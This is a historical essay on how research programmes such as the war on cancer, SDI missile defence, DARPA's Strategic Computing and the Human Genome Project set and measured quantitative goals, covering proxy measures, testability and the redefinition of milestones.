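In 1982 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told the institute's director, Vincent DeVita, that it was an "unfair public misconception" that the virus programme had failed. He cited oncogenes, genes that can turn a cell cancerous.

Researchers in the programme had found mutants of a chicken tumour virus that made cells cancerous at 34°C but not at 41°C. The virus multiplied at both temperatures, so infection alone could not explain the cancer. Further work pointed to a single gene, *src*. Two of the programme's leaders, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, proposed that animals inherit oncogenes in their own DNA, usually switched off, and that radiation or chemicals can switch them on. Huebner thought some of these genes had come from viruses,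 but the chicken virus had picked up its cancer gene from a cell. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* (2025) recounts how Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed in 1976 that normal cells have their own forms of such genes, work for which they received a Nobel Prize in 1989.

This discovery became part of the foundation of modern cancer biology and overturned the expectation that most cancers would prove to be infections. In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue that the programme's planning and network of laboratories directly contributed to the change. Earlier historians had treated the oncogene theory as a clean break with the search for viruses.

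The programme had other benefits. Stephen O'Brien, a geneticist at the institute, credited its money with preparing researchers to recognise that a virus causes AIDS. Work on tumour viruses, which the 1971 Act sped up, also contributed to the first gene cloning, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1980 researchers isolated a virus now known to cause a rare adult leukaemia, so the 1964 assumption was true in a narrow sense. In 1983 others found two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, and a vaccine against them became available in 2006.

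The programme's defenders therefore have a good case that open-ended biology funded in the name of a cancer vaccine was worthwhile. That case supports the research but not the milestones, because a manager checking progress toward a leukaemia vaccine in 1976 would have had little reason to count Bishop and Varmus's result as a success. How much the contracts themselves added is also uncertain. One scientist close to the programme told *Science* that grants could have produced everything the contracts did at a sixth to a tenth of the cost, but this was an impression that can't be tested. Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, thinks the campaign of 1971 failed at first simply because people knew too little about the disease.

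### Cancer goals with dates

By 1976, critics of the wider cancer programme said, among other things, that it raised false hopes and that it spent too much on basic research or, according to others, too little, a report in the National Cancer Institute's archives says. The bicentennial passed without a cure, and officials have since set three more goals with target dates.

| Year set | Goal | Due | Result |
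|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Conquer cancer | 1976 | Death rate still rising |
| 1984 | Halve the death rate | 2000 | Rate about 6% below its 1985 level |
| 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | About 596,000 US cancer deaths that year |
| 2022 | Halve the death rate | 2047 | Open |

The death rates are age-adjusted, meaning statisticians recalculate them as though the population's mix of ages had never changed. Otherwise the rates would rise just because people were living long enough to get cancer.

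The goal for 2000 had the most detailed plan behind it. The institute set numerical objectives for prevention, screening and treatment, such as cutting the share of adults who smoked from 34% to 15%. The Cancer Letter (1985) reported how each objective related to expected changes in the number of cases and deaths. It also reported that the plan called for doubling the budget to $2 billion by 1990.

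The institute received roughly $1.6 billion in 1990, and about 23% of adults still smoked in 2000. The death rate kept rising until 1991, then began to fall. So the goal failed by a wide margin, but anyone could see that, and the smoking figures showed one place where the plan had gone wrong. Peter Greenwald, who directed the institute's prevention work, later told The Cancer Letter that the early goals had been valuable because they focused the prevention effort. He also did not want to be "stuck with a set of objectives written in 1990".

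The goal for 2015 was much looser. In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the National Cancer Institute, told its advisory board that he wanted "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, 2003). He called this a challenge goal, but when board members questioned him in June, he insisted that it was not an unrealistic expectation (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015*, 2003). The cancer death rate fell by about a sixth between 2003 and 2015, faster than in the 1990s but nowhere near elimination. Nobody has a national measure of suffering from cancer, so there was no way to check whether that half of the goal had been met.

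In February 2022 President Joe Biden set the goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years, which requires an average fall of about 2.7% a year. By 2023 the rate was about 142 deaths per 100,000 people, 34% below its 1991 peak, an average fall of 1.3% a year. Between 2016 and 2019 it fell by about 2.3% a year, but even 25 years at that pace would cut it by only 44%. The goal could still be met, but the rate would have to fall about twice as fast as it has since 1991. The population is also growing and ageing, and the American Cancer Society projected about 626,000 cancer deaths for 2026, more than in 2015.

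### Survival or mortality

In the 1980s the institute's supporters often preferred a more encouraging measure, five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. In 1984 *The Cancer Letter* wrote of raising it to 75% or more by 2000. In 1986 John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at the institute, and Elaine Smith argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers in the whole population. That rate had risen by almost 9% between 1962 and 1982, while reported survival improved. They concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer and should shift research from treatment toward prevention.

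Five-year survival can improve even while more people die, because it is measured from diagnosis. Consider a group of patients who all die of cancer at 70. If doctors diagnose them at 67, when they notice symptoms, none is alive five years later, and five-year survival is 0%. If a screening test finds the same cancers at 60, all of them are alive at 65, and five-year survival is 100%. They still die at 70, but they have known about their cancer for seven more years. Statisticians call this lead-time bias, because the only thing that changed was how long before death the cancer was diagnosed.

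Screening can also find tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them survive five years. If a new test finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, who all survive, then the five-year survival rate rises from 40% to 70% (140 of 200 patients), even though the same 60 people die.

In a 2000 paper in *JAMA*, Gilbert Welch and two colleagues compared survival and death rates for the 20 most common solid tumours between the early 1950s and the early 1990s. Five-year survival improved for all 20, but the death rate fell for only 12 and rose for the other 8. The correlation between the change in survival and the change in mortality was zero. Survival did tend to improve more where the number of diagnosed cases had grown more, as one would expect if doctors were finding more tumours and finding them earlier. Treatment may still have helped,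 but nobody could tell whether it had from a rise in survival. An institute that adopted survival as its target could reach it by screening more people, which would be an example of Goodhart's law even if everyone acted in good faith.

The death rate has weaknesses too. Combining all cancers hid successes in the 1970s and 1980s, because deaths from lung cancer, mostly caused by smoking, outweighed the gains from much better treatment of childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer. Bailar and Smith acknowledged the progress against rarer cancers but thought it too small to change the total. The rate also moves slowly. Many of the people who died of lung cancer in 1985 had started smoking before the institute existed, and a fall in deaths after people give up cigarettes is little evidence of whether laboratory research is going well. Although the death rate is a good measure of what the public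 wants from a cancer programme, it is little help to managers deciding what to do next year.

A randomised trial can avoid this problem for a particular treatment. Doctors assign patients by chance to the new treatment or the old one and count survival from that day. Early diagnosis then raises both groups' figures equally, so if patients on the new treatment live longer, they really have gained time.

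## Missile defence and machine intelligence, 1983–1993

In 1983 the United States set out to develop a defence against a full-scale nuclear attack. Its first realistic trial would be a nuclear war, whereas doctors can try a cancer treatment on a few hundred patients before they offer it to everyone. In the same year DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a ten-year effort to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. DARPA could test its machines as often as it liked, but this helped less than one might expect.

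### From obsolete weapons to Phase I

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked the country's scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its planners wanted to attack Soviet missiles in layers. Weapons in orbit would fire at the rockets in the few minutes their engines burned, before each rocket released about ten warheads and any number of decoys. Other weapons would attack the warheads as they coasted through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and again in the last 40 seconds or so. Software would have to find the targets, assign the weapons and check the results.

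The aim soon became more modest. In the White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), issued in May, Reagan described the programme as research into whether and how defences could contribute to his vision. By 1987 the Pentagon office in charge, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), was planning to deploy a defence in three phases. The first was meant to make Soviet planners less confident about how an attack would turn out, the second to stop the Soviet Union from destroying many military targets, and only the third to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, SDIO maintained that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield, although much of the public thought they had.

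Nobody could measure the confidence of Soviet planners, so Phase I needed a proxy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set a minimum level of performance. In a paper published by the State Department, they explained that a proper requirement would specify how well the defence had to work at each point in a battle, for a series of possible attacks. Writing this would take time, so they set provisional thresholds based on overall results. According to published accounts, the main threshold was to stop about 30% of the warheads in a first Soviet wave, which would let through about 3,500 warheads from a wave of 5,000.

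SDIO argued that a partial defence could save a larger share of targets than the share of warheads it stopped, and the Office of Technology Assessment gave an example. In it, 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, with one aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the rest, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires at random, it stops half the warheads and saves about 312 targets. If it first protects the targets that face a single warhead, then as many of the others as it can, it still stops about half the warheads but saves 666 targets. This works well for missile silos, because the country can lose some and retaliate with the others, but it doesn't help people in cities left undefended. It also requires sensors that can tell warheads from decoys, which nobody had shown to be possible.

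### Cheaper to extend than to defeat

In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said that a missile defence must be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). A defence is survivable if it can keep working when the enemy attacks it, and cost-effective at the margin if extending it costs less than defeating the extension.

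If the Soviet Union could add a warhead for $2 million and the United States had to spend $5 million to stop it, the Soviet Union could keep ahead indefinitely, and a defence would encourage it to build more missiles. If the costs were reversed, building extra missiles would waste money. The Joint Chiefs' threshold measured how well a defence would perform against a given attack, whereas Nitze's criteria also covered how the attacker would respond.

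The last criterion could naturally be measured in money, but the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) did not keep strictly to that measure. Its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) called the criterion "much more than an economic concept" and sought defences that could keep up their performance "more easily" than an enemy could defeat them. It is harder to tell when a defence has failed that test than when it has missed a dollar figure.

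It was also doubtful whether the satellites could survive an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that Soviet missiles fired straight up at them would be a significant threat in all three phases, especially the first two. It also found that SDIO had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defences in space, a situation in which each might gain a lot by shooting first.

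### Why Parnas would not trust the software

In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from SDIO's panel on battle-management computing. He resigned because he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for this job, not because he objected to military research. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons.

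Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that can hold 10 tons and 12 tons can almost certainly hold 11, because a small change in the load makes a small change in the stress. But a large program can be in an enormous number of states, and it may fail in one of them even though it works in all the similar ones that anybody has tried. Programmers therefore depend heavily on a reliable description of what the program must do, realistic tests, and the chance to fix errors that appear in use. Parnas argued that missile defence would have none of these.

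The description, or specification, would have to state how to tell warheads from decoys, but the enemy would design both and could change them on the day of the battle. The programmers also could not know which satellites and communication links would still be working. A mathematical proof that the program was correct would not solve this, since it would show only that the program matched its specification, which might be wrong.

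Parnas described how the military tested aircraft software. Even a minor change led to extensive tests on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle, and errors still turned up in combat. Nobody could test missile defence software this way, because that would require staging a mass nuclear attack.

Software also becomes reliable largely because people fix it while it is in use. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people wrote debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile attack would be over too quickly for such repairs, so the software had to work the first time. Some researchers now think the same is true of aligning superhuman AI.

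Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence" that the effort had succeeded. Tests might not provide enough evidence, since a defence that would work and one that would fail could pass exactly the same ones. The country would then learn which it had only during a missile attack.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drafted a reply that July, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas's argument rested on facts about this particular system, above all that the enemy would determine part of what the software had to do.

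### Testing a defence in pieces

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its report, *Summer Study 1985*, in December 1985. Its members agreed with him that such large software would always contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of war. They still thought the software was feasible, provided that SDIO changed the design of the whole defence to make it so.

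Contractors had started with the sensors and weapons and treated battle management as an addition that would account for less than 5% of the cost. Their designs relied on tight coordination, and the panel did not think anyone could test them adequately. It preferred to divide the defence into small battle groups of satellites, each able to pick its own targets with its own sensors. Engineers could test each group by itself. If every group worked and none depended on the others, the whole defence should work.

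The panel compared this with how planners judge their own nuclear missiles. If one type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they can expect about 80% to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. But groups that do not coordinate will sometimes fire at the same missile. The panel's simulations suggested that a decentralised defence would need about 20% more shots to destroy the same number of targets.

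This was a serious answer, and it was useful for other programmes. If nobody can test a design, it may be worth paying for a different one that can be tested. NASA had not needed to do this because it could fly a complete Saturn V. But the inference from parts to whole holds only if the parts fail independently. If every battle group relies on the same mistaken description of a Soviet decoy, they will all fail within the same few minutes, however many of them passed their tests. The panel wanted several manufacturers to supply different hardware and software, which would help against programming mistakes but not much against a trick that none of the designers had thought of.

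The panel also kept some coordination, such as ranking the warheads in mid-flight so that too many did not reach one area together. It admitted that this coordination would be difficult to test directly and would depend on simulation. Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official, shared this worry in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, where he said that testing one interceptor against one missile would be "meaningless" and asked how anyone could test many against many.

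The Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel on the question included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a leading member of the Eastport group. In 1988 the office reached a conclusion closer to Parnas's. It saw a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the defence was used in a real war, and it defined such a failure, arbitrarily, as a loss of at least 90% of performance. It did not quantify the probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously. Big systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable, but only after long use and many modifications.

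SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable and that the military had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's AEGIS ship defences without complete system tests. But Minuteman is a weak precedent because one missile's failure counts against only that missile. A paper written for SDIO, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, also found that the technology likely to be available would fall short of the testing the defence needed.

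### Beams and a bullet

The weapons were easier to measure. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, reported on directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. All the candidates needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power or related measures, and some needed far more. The group estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn enough to judge whether such weapons could be effective and survive attack.

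Fermi's k had also started below its target, but that target was always 1. The Soviet Union could raise the power a laser needed by toughening its rockets or making them burn out sooner.

SDIO left beam weapons for the later phases and planned to begin with interceptors that destroyed warheads by hitting them. It had some evidence that this could work. On June 10, 1984, after three failures, an Army interceptor launched from the Pacific atoll of Kwajalein struck a dummy warhead more than 160 kilometres up, at a closing speed of about six kilometres per second.

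In 1993 the *New York Times* reported allegations that the Army had rigged the test with a beacon on the target. Congress's auditors concluded in 1994 that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it to a real collision. But the Army had heated the target and flown it side-on, which more than doubled its infrared signal compared with the original plan, and had not told Congress. For earlier flights, the Army had also prepared to set off explosives on the target after a near miss so that Soviet observers would think it had been hit. Those interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the Army dropped it before the 1984 flight.

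The auditors thought the changes to the target were reasonable for an early experiment. On that view, the test was good evidence that one interceptor could find and hit one bright object whose arrival everyone expected. The interceptor did not have to pick a warhead out of a crowd of decoys, which was the source of most of the uncertainty.

### The decision planned for 1993

SDIO wanted the president to be able to decide on Phase I in 1993. A group of outside advisers thought this was too much to decide at once. Their *Report of the Strategic Defense Milestone Panel* (1988), for the Defense Science Board, recommended six steps, each with its own decision and each useful even if the programme went no further. The first was 100 ground-based interceptors at a single site, which might stop an accidental launch or a very small attack. The second was better warning satellites, which the country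 would want whatever it did about interceptors. The defence would not meet the Joint Chiefs' requirement until about the fifth step, when it gained interceptors in orbit.

Meanwhile the design kept changing. In January 1990 SDIO added Brilliant Pebbles, many small interceptors in orbit that could each find and attack missiles largely on their own. They reduced or removed the need for other space systems in the 1988 design, according to *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture*, a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. The new design was closer to what the Eastport group had wanted, but it made tests of the old one less relevant.

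The GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) reported SDIO's cost estimates for Phase I as $69.6 billion to $87 billion and warned that there would be no integrated tests of the whole system by 1993. GAO advised Congress not to pay for full-scale development of any part until a stable design had undergone such tests. A year later, GAO testified that SDIO had been willing to support a presidential decision with far less information about performance than it had first thought necessary. For a time, the planned date of that decision did not change.

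The Cold War ended before the 1993 decision was due. In 1991 the administration turned to protection against limited or accidental strikes, and GAO reported that the administration had postponed the decision. Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of SDI in May 1993, after the country had spent roughly $30 billion on it. He renamed the office that ran it and narrowed its mission.

### DARPA's charts

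Parnas had also dismissed the idea that artificial intelligence would make the missile-defence software work. He was especially wary of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed, he wrote, until nobody could predict what the program would do. For some tasks there were no specialists to copy, since nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

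DARPA was investing heavily in such programs. Its Strategic Computing plan of October 1983 proposed to spend about $600 million over five years. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the total by 1993 at about $1 billion.

The planners worked backwards from three military applications: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. They worked out what abilities these would need, such as vision, speech and expert reasoning, then how fast the computers had to be, and then what kinds of chips DARPA should pay for. Because many projects could use the same abilities, DARPA expected work on the three applications to advance machine intelligence in general.

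The planners used the same reasoning to derive their numbers. They estimated that a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The planners expected the vehicle's vision system to need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second. They estimated that the naval system would need 20,000 rules.

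They also set yearly tests for the vehicle. It was to follow a clear road at up to 10 km/h in 1985, avoid obstacles at up to 20 km/h in 1986 and cross open desert at up to 5 km/h in 1987. Anyone with a stopwatch could check these results, while SDIO had no tests that were as easy to check. The plan's weak point was inferring intelligence from numerical targets. The planners had extrapolated from small laboratory programs, and they had no theory for predicting whether a program with three times as many rules would be three times as capable, or capable of anything new.

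Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted applications he could show to Congress and the armed services. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, was more interested in building up the underlying technology and doubted that anyone could schedule discoveries. The plan partly reflected both views, but its yearly demonstrations suited Cooper's better.

### Targets met on a familiar road

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the eight-wheeled vehicle and tested it near Denver. Matthew Turk and three colleagues, who worked on its vision, reported in 1988 that it had followed a paved road for up to 4.5 kilometres at speeds up to 10 km/h in public demonstrations. Later runs reached about 20 km/h. In 1987, with software from Hughes Research Laboratories, the vehicle drove about 600 metres over rough ground with ravines and large rocks at about 3 km/h. Nobody had made a cross-country drive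 like that before. The vehicle roughly met its road targets, somewhat late, but fell short of its cross-country targets.

Roland and Shiman describe a fragile road-driving system that behaved differently from one day to the next as the light changed. Dirt on the pavement, tree shadows and patches of fresh asphalt could confuse it, as could the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. The target was a speed, and the easiest way to raise it was to get to know the track. With another demonstration always approaching, the engineers had good reason to make the vehicle work on that road rather than learn how a machine might see roads in general.

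A German experiment also shows that speed alone is a poor measure of a self-driving vehicle's ability. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's van drove itself at 96 km/h, far above DARPA's eventual target, on a stretch of motorway without traffic. Dickmanns had designed its software to exploit the motorway's clear markings and gentle curves. The engineering was excellent, but the van could not have crossed a desert at any speed.

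Rule counts had the same problem. The best-known expert system of the time, XCON, chose the parts for computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. By the end of the 1980s it had more than 10,000 rules, well above the estimate for DARPA's vehicle, but it could still only configure computers. By 1985, Parnas had read that it was a "maintenance nightmare".

Some parts of Strategic Computing did well. In 1988 Sphinx, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words from speakers who were not in its training data. The Pacific Fleet got an expert system that helped its staff reassign ships, and DARPA's funding helped establish computers with many processors working in parallel. The pilot's assistant ran in simulators but never entered service in a fighter.

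Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced useful technologies but not machine intelligence, and stress that its parts were never integrated. DARPA was developing chips, computers, software and applications at the same time, although on the chart each depended on the one below. The vehicle's engineers had a demonstration to give and could not wait for a new kind of computer, so they used what was available. Budgets and managers also changed. In the late 1980s DARPA ended the vehicle's demonstrations, and it later moved its emphasis to high-performance computing, where it could set a target of a trillion operations per second and tell whether it had been met.

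The charts also had no row for neural networks, the method that later worked. By 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had trained a small neural network to steer the university's robot van from camera images. DARPA helped pay for the work. The network scored zero on the plan's measure of expert reasoning because it learned from examples and contained no if-then rules.

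## The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project, 1988–2023

DARPA's planners had counted an expert system's rules without knowing how many would make a machine intelligent. The biologists who proposed to sequence the human genome, or read all of a person's DNA in order, knew how much there was to read. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and one set of human chromosomes has about 3 billion of them. By 1987 laboratories had read just over 2 million, or about 0.07%.

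The biologist David Baltimore guessed that sequencing the human genome would take a century, which was about right for the technology of 1985, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*. *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a report by a National Research Council committee of 15 biologists, estimated that a skilled worker could read at most about 100,000 bases a year at roughly $1 each. At that rate, the whole genome would have taken 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee therefore advised against large-scale sequencing with existing methods. It proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years and starting with maps, trial runs and better tools.

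### Improvement in steps of five to ten

The committee wanted each project in the programme to have the potential to improve the scale or efficiency of the work five- to tenfold. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA sequenced by then was 150,000 bases. A laboratory that proposed to sequence a million bases would qualify, but one that wanted to study a single 10,000-base gene by standard methods would need other funding. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson's history of the staff and advisers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes this requirement as a call for quantitative goals.

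The committee also sketched three five-year periods. In each period, the same money would cover work five times as complex as in the one before. Two fivefold gains would cut the cost per base 25-fold, from between $1 and $2 to between 4 and 8 cents. In November 2002 the project was producing finished sequence for less than 9 cents a base.

This was a good forecast, considering that experts disagreed widely about which technology would deliver the gains. People can set a target of that kind without knowing which technology will meet it, as long as the target is too large for a laboratory to reach by doing the same thing slightly faster.

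### Three plans and their units

The Human Genome Project officially began in October 1990, with NIH and the Department of Energy running the American part. Its first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1990), set targets for two kinds of map and for sequencing.

A genetic map shows the order of markers, which are places where DNA varies between people, based on how often parents pass them on together. Its unit of distance is the centimorgan. Two markers one centimorgan apart become separated in about 1% of egg or sperm cells, and in humans that distance corresponds to roughly a million bases. The plan called for markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart, which takes 600 to 1,500 markers. A physical map measures distance in bases. Its landmarks are short sequences that each occur only once in the genome, and the plan called for one about every 100,000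 bases, or 30,000 in all.

By 1991 the genetic map was in doubt because the standard markers were slow to work with. Researchers then developed a new type, based on short repeated stretches of DNA, that laboratories could test quickly and share easily. Most groups switched, and by September 1994 the project had a map with markers about one centimorgan apart. The switch counted as progress because the planners had specified the map's resolution and left the method open. DARPA measured progress by counting rules, so a switch to neural networks would not have counted.

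The first plan's sequencing targets were a cost of 50 cents a base and 10 million bases of human DNA. Francis Collins, who directed NIH's genome centre, and David Galas, who had run the Energy Department's programme, published the second plan, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, in 1993. They thought the project might reach 50 cents by 1996 but that sequencing would still be much too slow, so they added a target of 50 million bases a year by 1998. Sequencing the human genome at that rate would have taken 60 years, so the target made sense only if capacity kept growing after 1998.

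Collins and Galas also pointed out that cost depends heavily on accuracy. A laboratory can sequence bases more cheaply by checking them less, so a price target needs an accuracy standard. The 1988 committee was willing to accept one error in 1,000 bases in the first version. The stretches of DNA that code for protein average about 200 bases, so about one in five of these stretches would have contained an error. By 1998 the standard for finished sequence was one error in 10,000 bases.

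The stricter standard mattered because biologists wanted to compare genomes. The committee had assumed that the two copies of a chromosome in one person differ at about one base in 100, but the true figure is closer to one in 1,000. With the looser standard, errors would have been about as common as real differences.

*The Human Genome Project*, a 2003 account by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's managers, describes an exercise in which two other centres checked randomly chosen files from each sequencing centre. Agency staff tracked the centres' weekly output of finished bases, and NIH phased out those that fell behind on production and cost.

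The project also sequenced the genomes of a bacterium, yeast, a roundworm and a fruit fly. These helped biologists interpret human genes and gave the centres practice on complete genomes before the human one. An international effort finished the yeast genome, which is about 0.5% the size of ours, in 1996.

The table combines targets from the plans with results, mostly from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

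| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | Markers 2–5 centimorgans apart | 1 centimorgan, September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000, October 1998 |
| Total DNA sequenced, all species | 80 million bases by 1998 | 291 million, October 1998 |
| Speed and cost | 500 million bases a year at no more than 25 cents each | Over 1,400 million at under 9 cents, November 2002 |
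| Model organisms | Bacterium, yeast, roundworm and fruit fly | All four finished by April 2003 |
| Common single-base differences between people | 100,000 mapped | 3.7 million, February 2003 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part at 99.99% accuracy | 99%, April 2003 |

Collins and colleagues give 98% instead of 99% in the last row. The published list of achievements also leaves out two goals that went less well. The first plan had aimed to support 600 trainees a year, but Collins and Galas dropped that goal as unattainable because universities could not train that many people across disciplines. Sequencing still cost about 50 cents a base in October 1998, a level the first plan had aimed for by the middle of the decade.

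### Celera and the working draft

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome before the public project did. Celera planned to break the whole genome into small pieces, read them and have computers reassemble them. The public project first divided the genome into long fragments, called clones, whose positions it had mapped. The public project's leaders worried that Celera's method would assemble pieces wrongly and that researchers might have to pay to see the results.

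That autumn the third five-year plan moved the public project's finishing date from 2005 to the end of 2003, though only about 6% of the human sequence was finished. Collins said that Celera's announcement had a "crystallizing effect" but that the public centres would have gone ahead anyway, according to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998). Many in the private sector did not believe him. The centres had been ahead of their targets for some time, so both accounts may be partly true.

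The plan also added a milestone, the working draft. Sequencing a clone had two stages. Machines first read many random pieces of it, and a computer joined the pieces where they overlapped. People then filled the gaps and resolved the doubtful places, which took more labour. A draft consisted mainly of clones that had completed only the first stage. By the end of 2001, draft and finished sequence together were to cover at least 90% of the genome with at least 99% accuracy. That accuracy standard allowed a hundred times as many errors as the standard for finished sequence.

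A draft was useful because a biologist looking for a disease gene could often find it in an imperfect sequence. It also gave the public project something to announce before Celera finished. The planners worried that people with narrower purposes might accept the draft as the final product, so they presented it as a stage the work had to go through anyway. They kept the completion date and the 99.99% accuracy standard.

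In February 1999 Collins proposed bringing the draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. Less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced, and the centres would have to raise their output about tenfold within months. Earlier attempts to more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed. The new sequencing machines worked badly at first, but by January 2000 the centres were reading a combined 1,000 bases a second.

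President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced the result on June 26, 2000, in a joint ceremony with Celera. Walgate, in *Public or private?*, reported that by that day the public project had covered 97% of the genome, sequenced 87% and brought 24% up to the final standard. The White House's description of the achievement as the "first survey of the entire human genome" was fair, but 87% was slightly short of the draft's own target. The version published in February 2001 covered more than 90%, according to *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Publishes Sequence and Analysis* (2001), from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the NIH body that Collins directed. The draft therefore met the original deadline with ten months to spare.

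### Was "complete" redefined?

The goal in 1988 was the complete sequence of the human genome. On April 14, 2003, the public consortium declared in NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) that the project was finished more than two years early, with "All Goals Achieved". According to *National Leaders Hail Completion of Genome Project* (2003), the leaders of six countries said that scientists had decoded "all the chapters" of the instruction book of human life.

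The sequence had 2.85 billion bases, with 341 gaps and about one error per 100,000 bases. It covered about 99% of the part of the genome that contains most genes. But it left out most of the highly repetitive DNA, including the centromeres, the regions that cells use to pull chromosomes apart when they divide. The machines of the time read only several hundred bases at once, so where the same sequence repeated for millions of bases, short pieces from different places looked alike and nobody could tell where each one belonged.

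The planners had disclosed this in a footnote to the 1998 plan, which NHGRI also gave to groups applying for sequencing money. They defined the finished genome as the portion that could be stably cloned and sequenced with the technology of the time, and warned that the centromeres and similar regions might not be done by 2003. Some of the institute's advisers had wanted such a definition because they feared that officials could otherwise simply declare the genome complete when the date arrived.

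So the project publicly narrowed the meaning of "complete" before it knew the result, which is much better than lowering the standard after missing it. Still, the definition was partly circular, since regions that the available methods could not finish no longer counted as failures. The list of goals published in 2003 was looser still, with a target of 95% of the gene-containing part. The 1998 plan did not mention that figure, and its sequencing goal was to "finish the complete human genome sequence", subject to the footnote. Collins and colleagues write that the centres agreed on quality goals for finished chromosomes before publishing the first one in 1999, so the figure may have come from those goals.

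Reporters who asked were told frankly that the sequence was unfinished, but that qualification didn't reach the heads of state. Genome Biology's *Human genome project completed* (2003) called the sequence "not completely complete" and quoted Collins as saying that the high-throughput phase was over.

The remaining 8% or so took until 2022. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium used newer machines, some of which could read more than 100,000 bases at a time, and a cell line whose two copies of each chromosome were nearly identical. The consortium added almost 200 million bases and predicted that they contained 99 more protein-coding genes. The cell line had no Y chromosome, and a complete Y sequence followed in 2023.

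Biologists lost little by using the 2003 version in the meantime, because it contained most of what they were looking for. The 8% it lacked was the hardest to sequence and was mostly repeats. A partial solution to a safety problem might be less useful, because the cases that current methods can't handle may matter most.

### The medicine that nobody had scheduled

The public had heard a different promise, about medicine. The first plan said the project would help people understand and eventually treat many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases. The White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) promised new ways to prevent, diagnose, treat and cure disease. Clinton said it was conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation.

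None of the three plans set a target for the number of patients diagnosed or treated. The planners had good reason to leave this out, because their project produced a tool that other researchers would have to use. The 1988 committee had said that even a complete sequence would not by itself explain human biology. But leaving it out meant that the project could meet every goal in its table without anyone learning whether it was on course to deliver the promised medical benefits.

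Some forecasts did have dates. In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick wrote in *JAMA* that by 2010 doctors might have predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions. By 2020 they expected new gene-based drugs for conditions including diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness.

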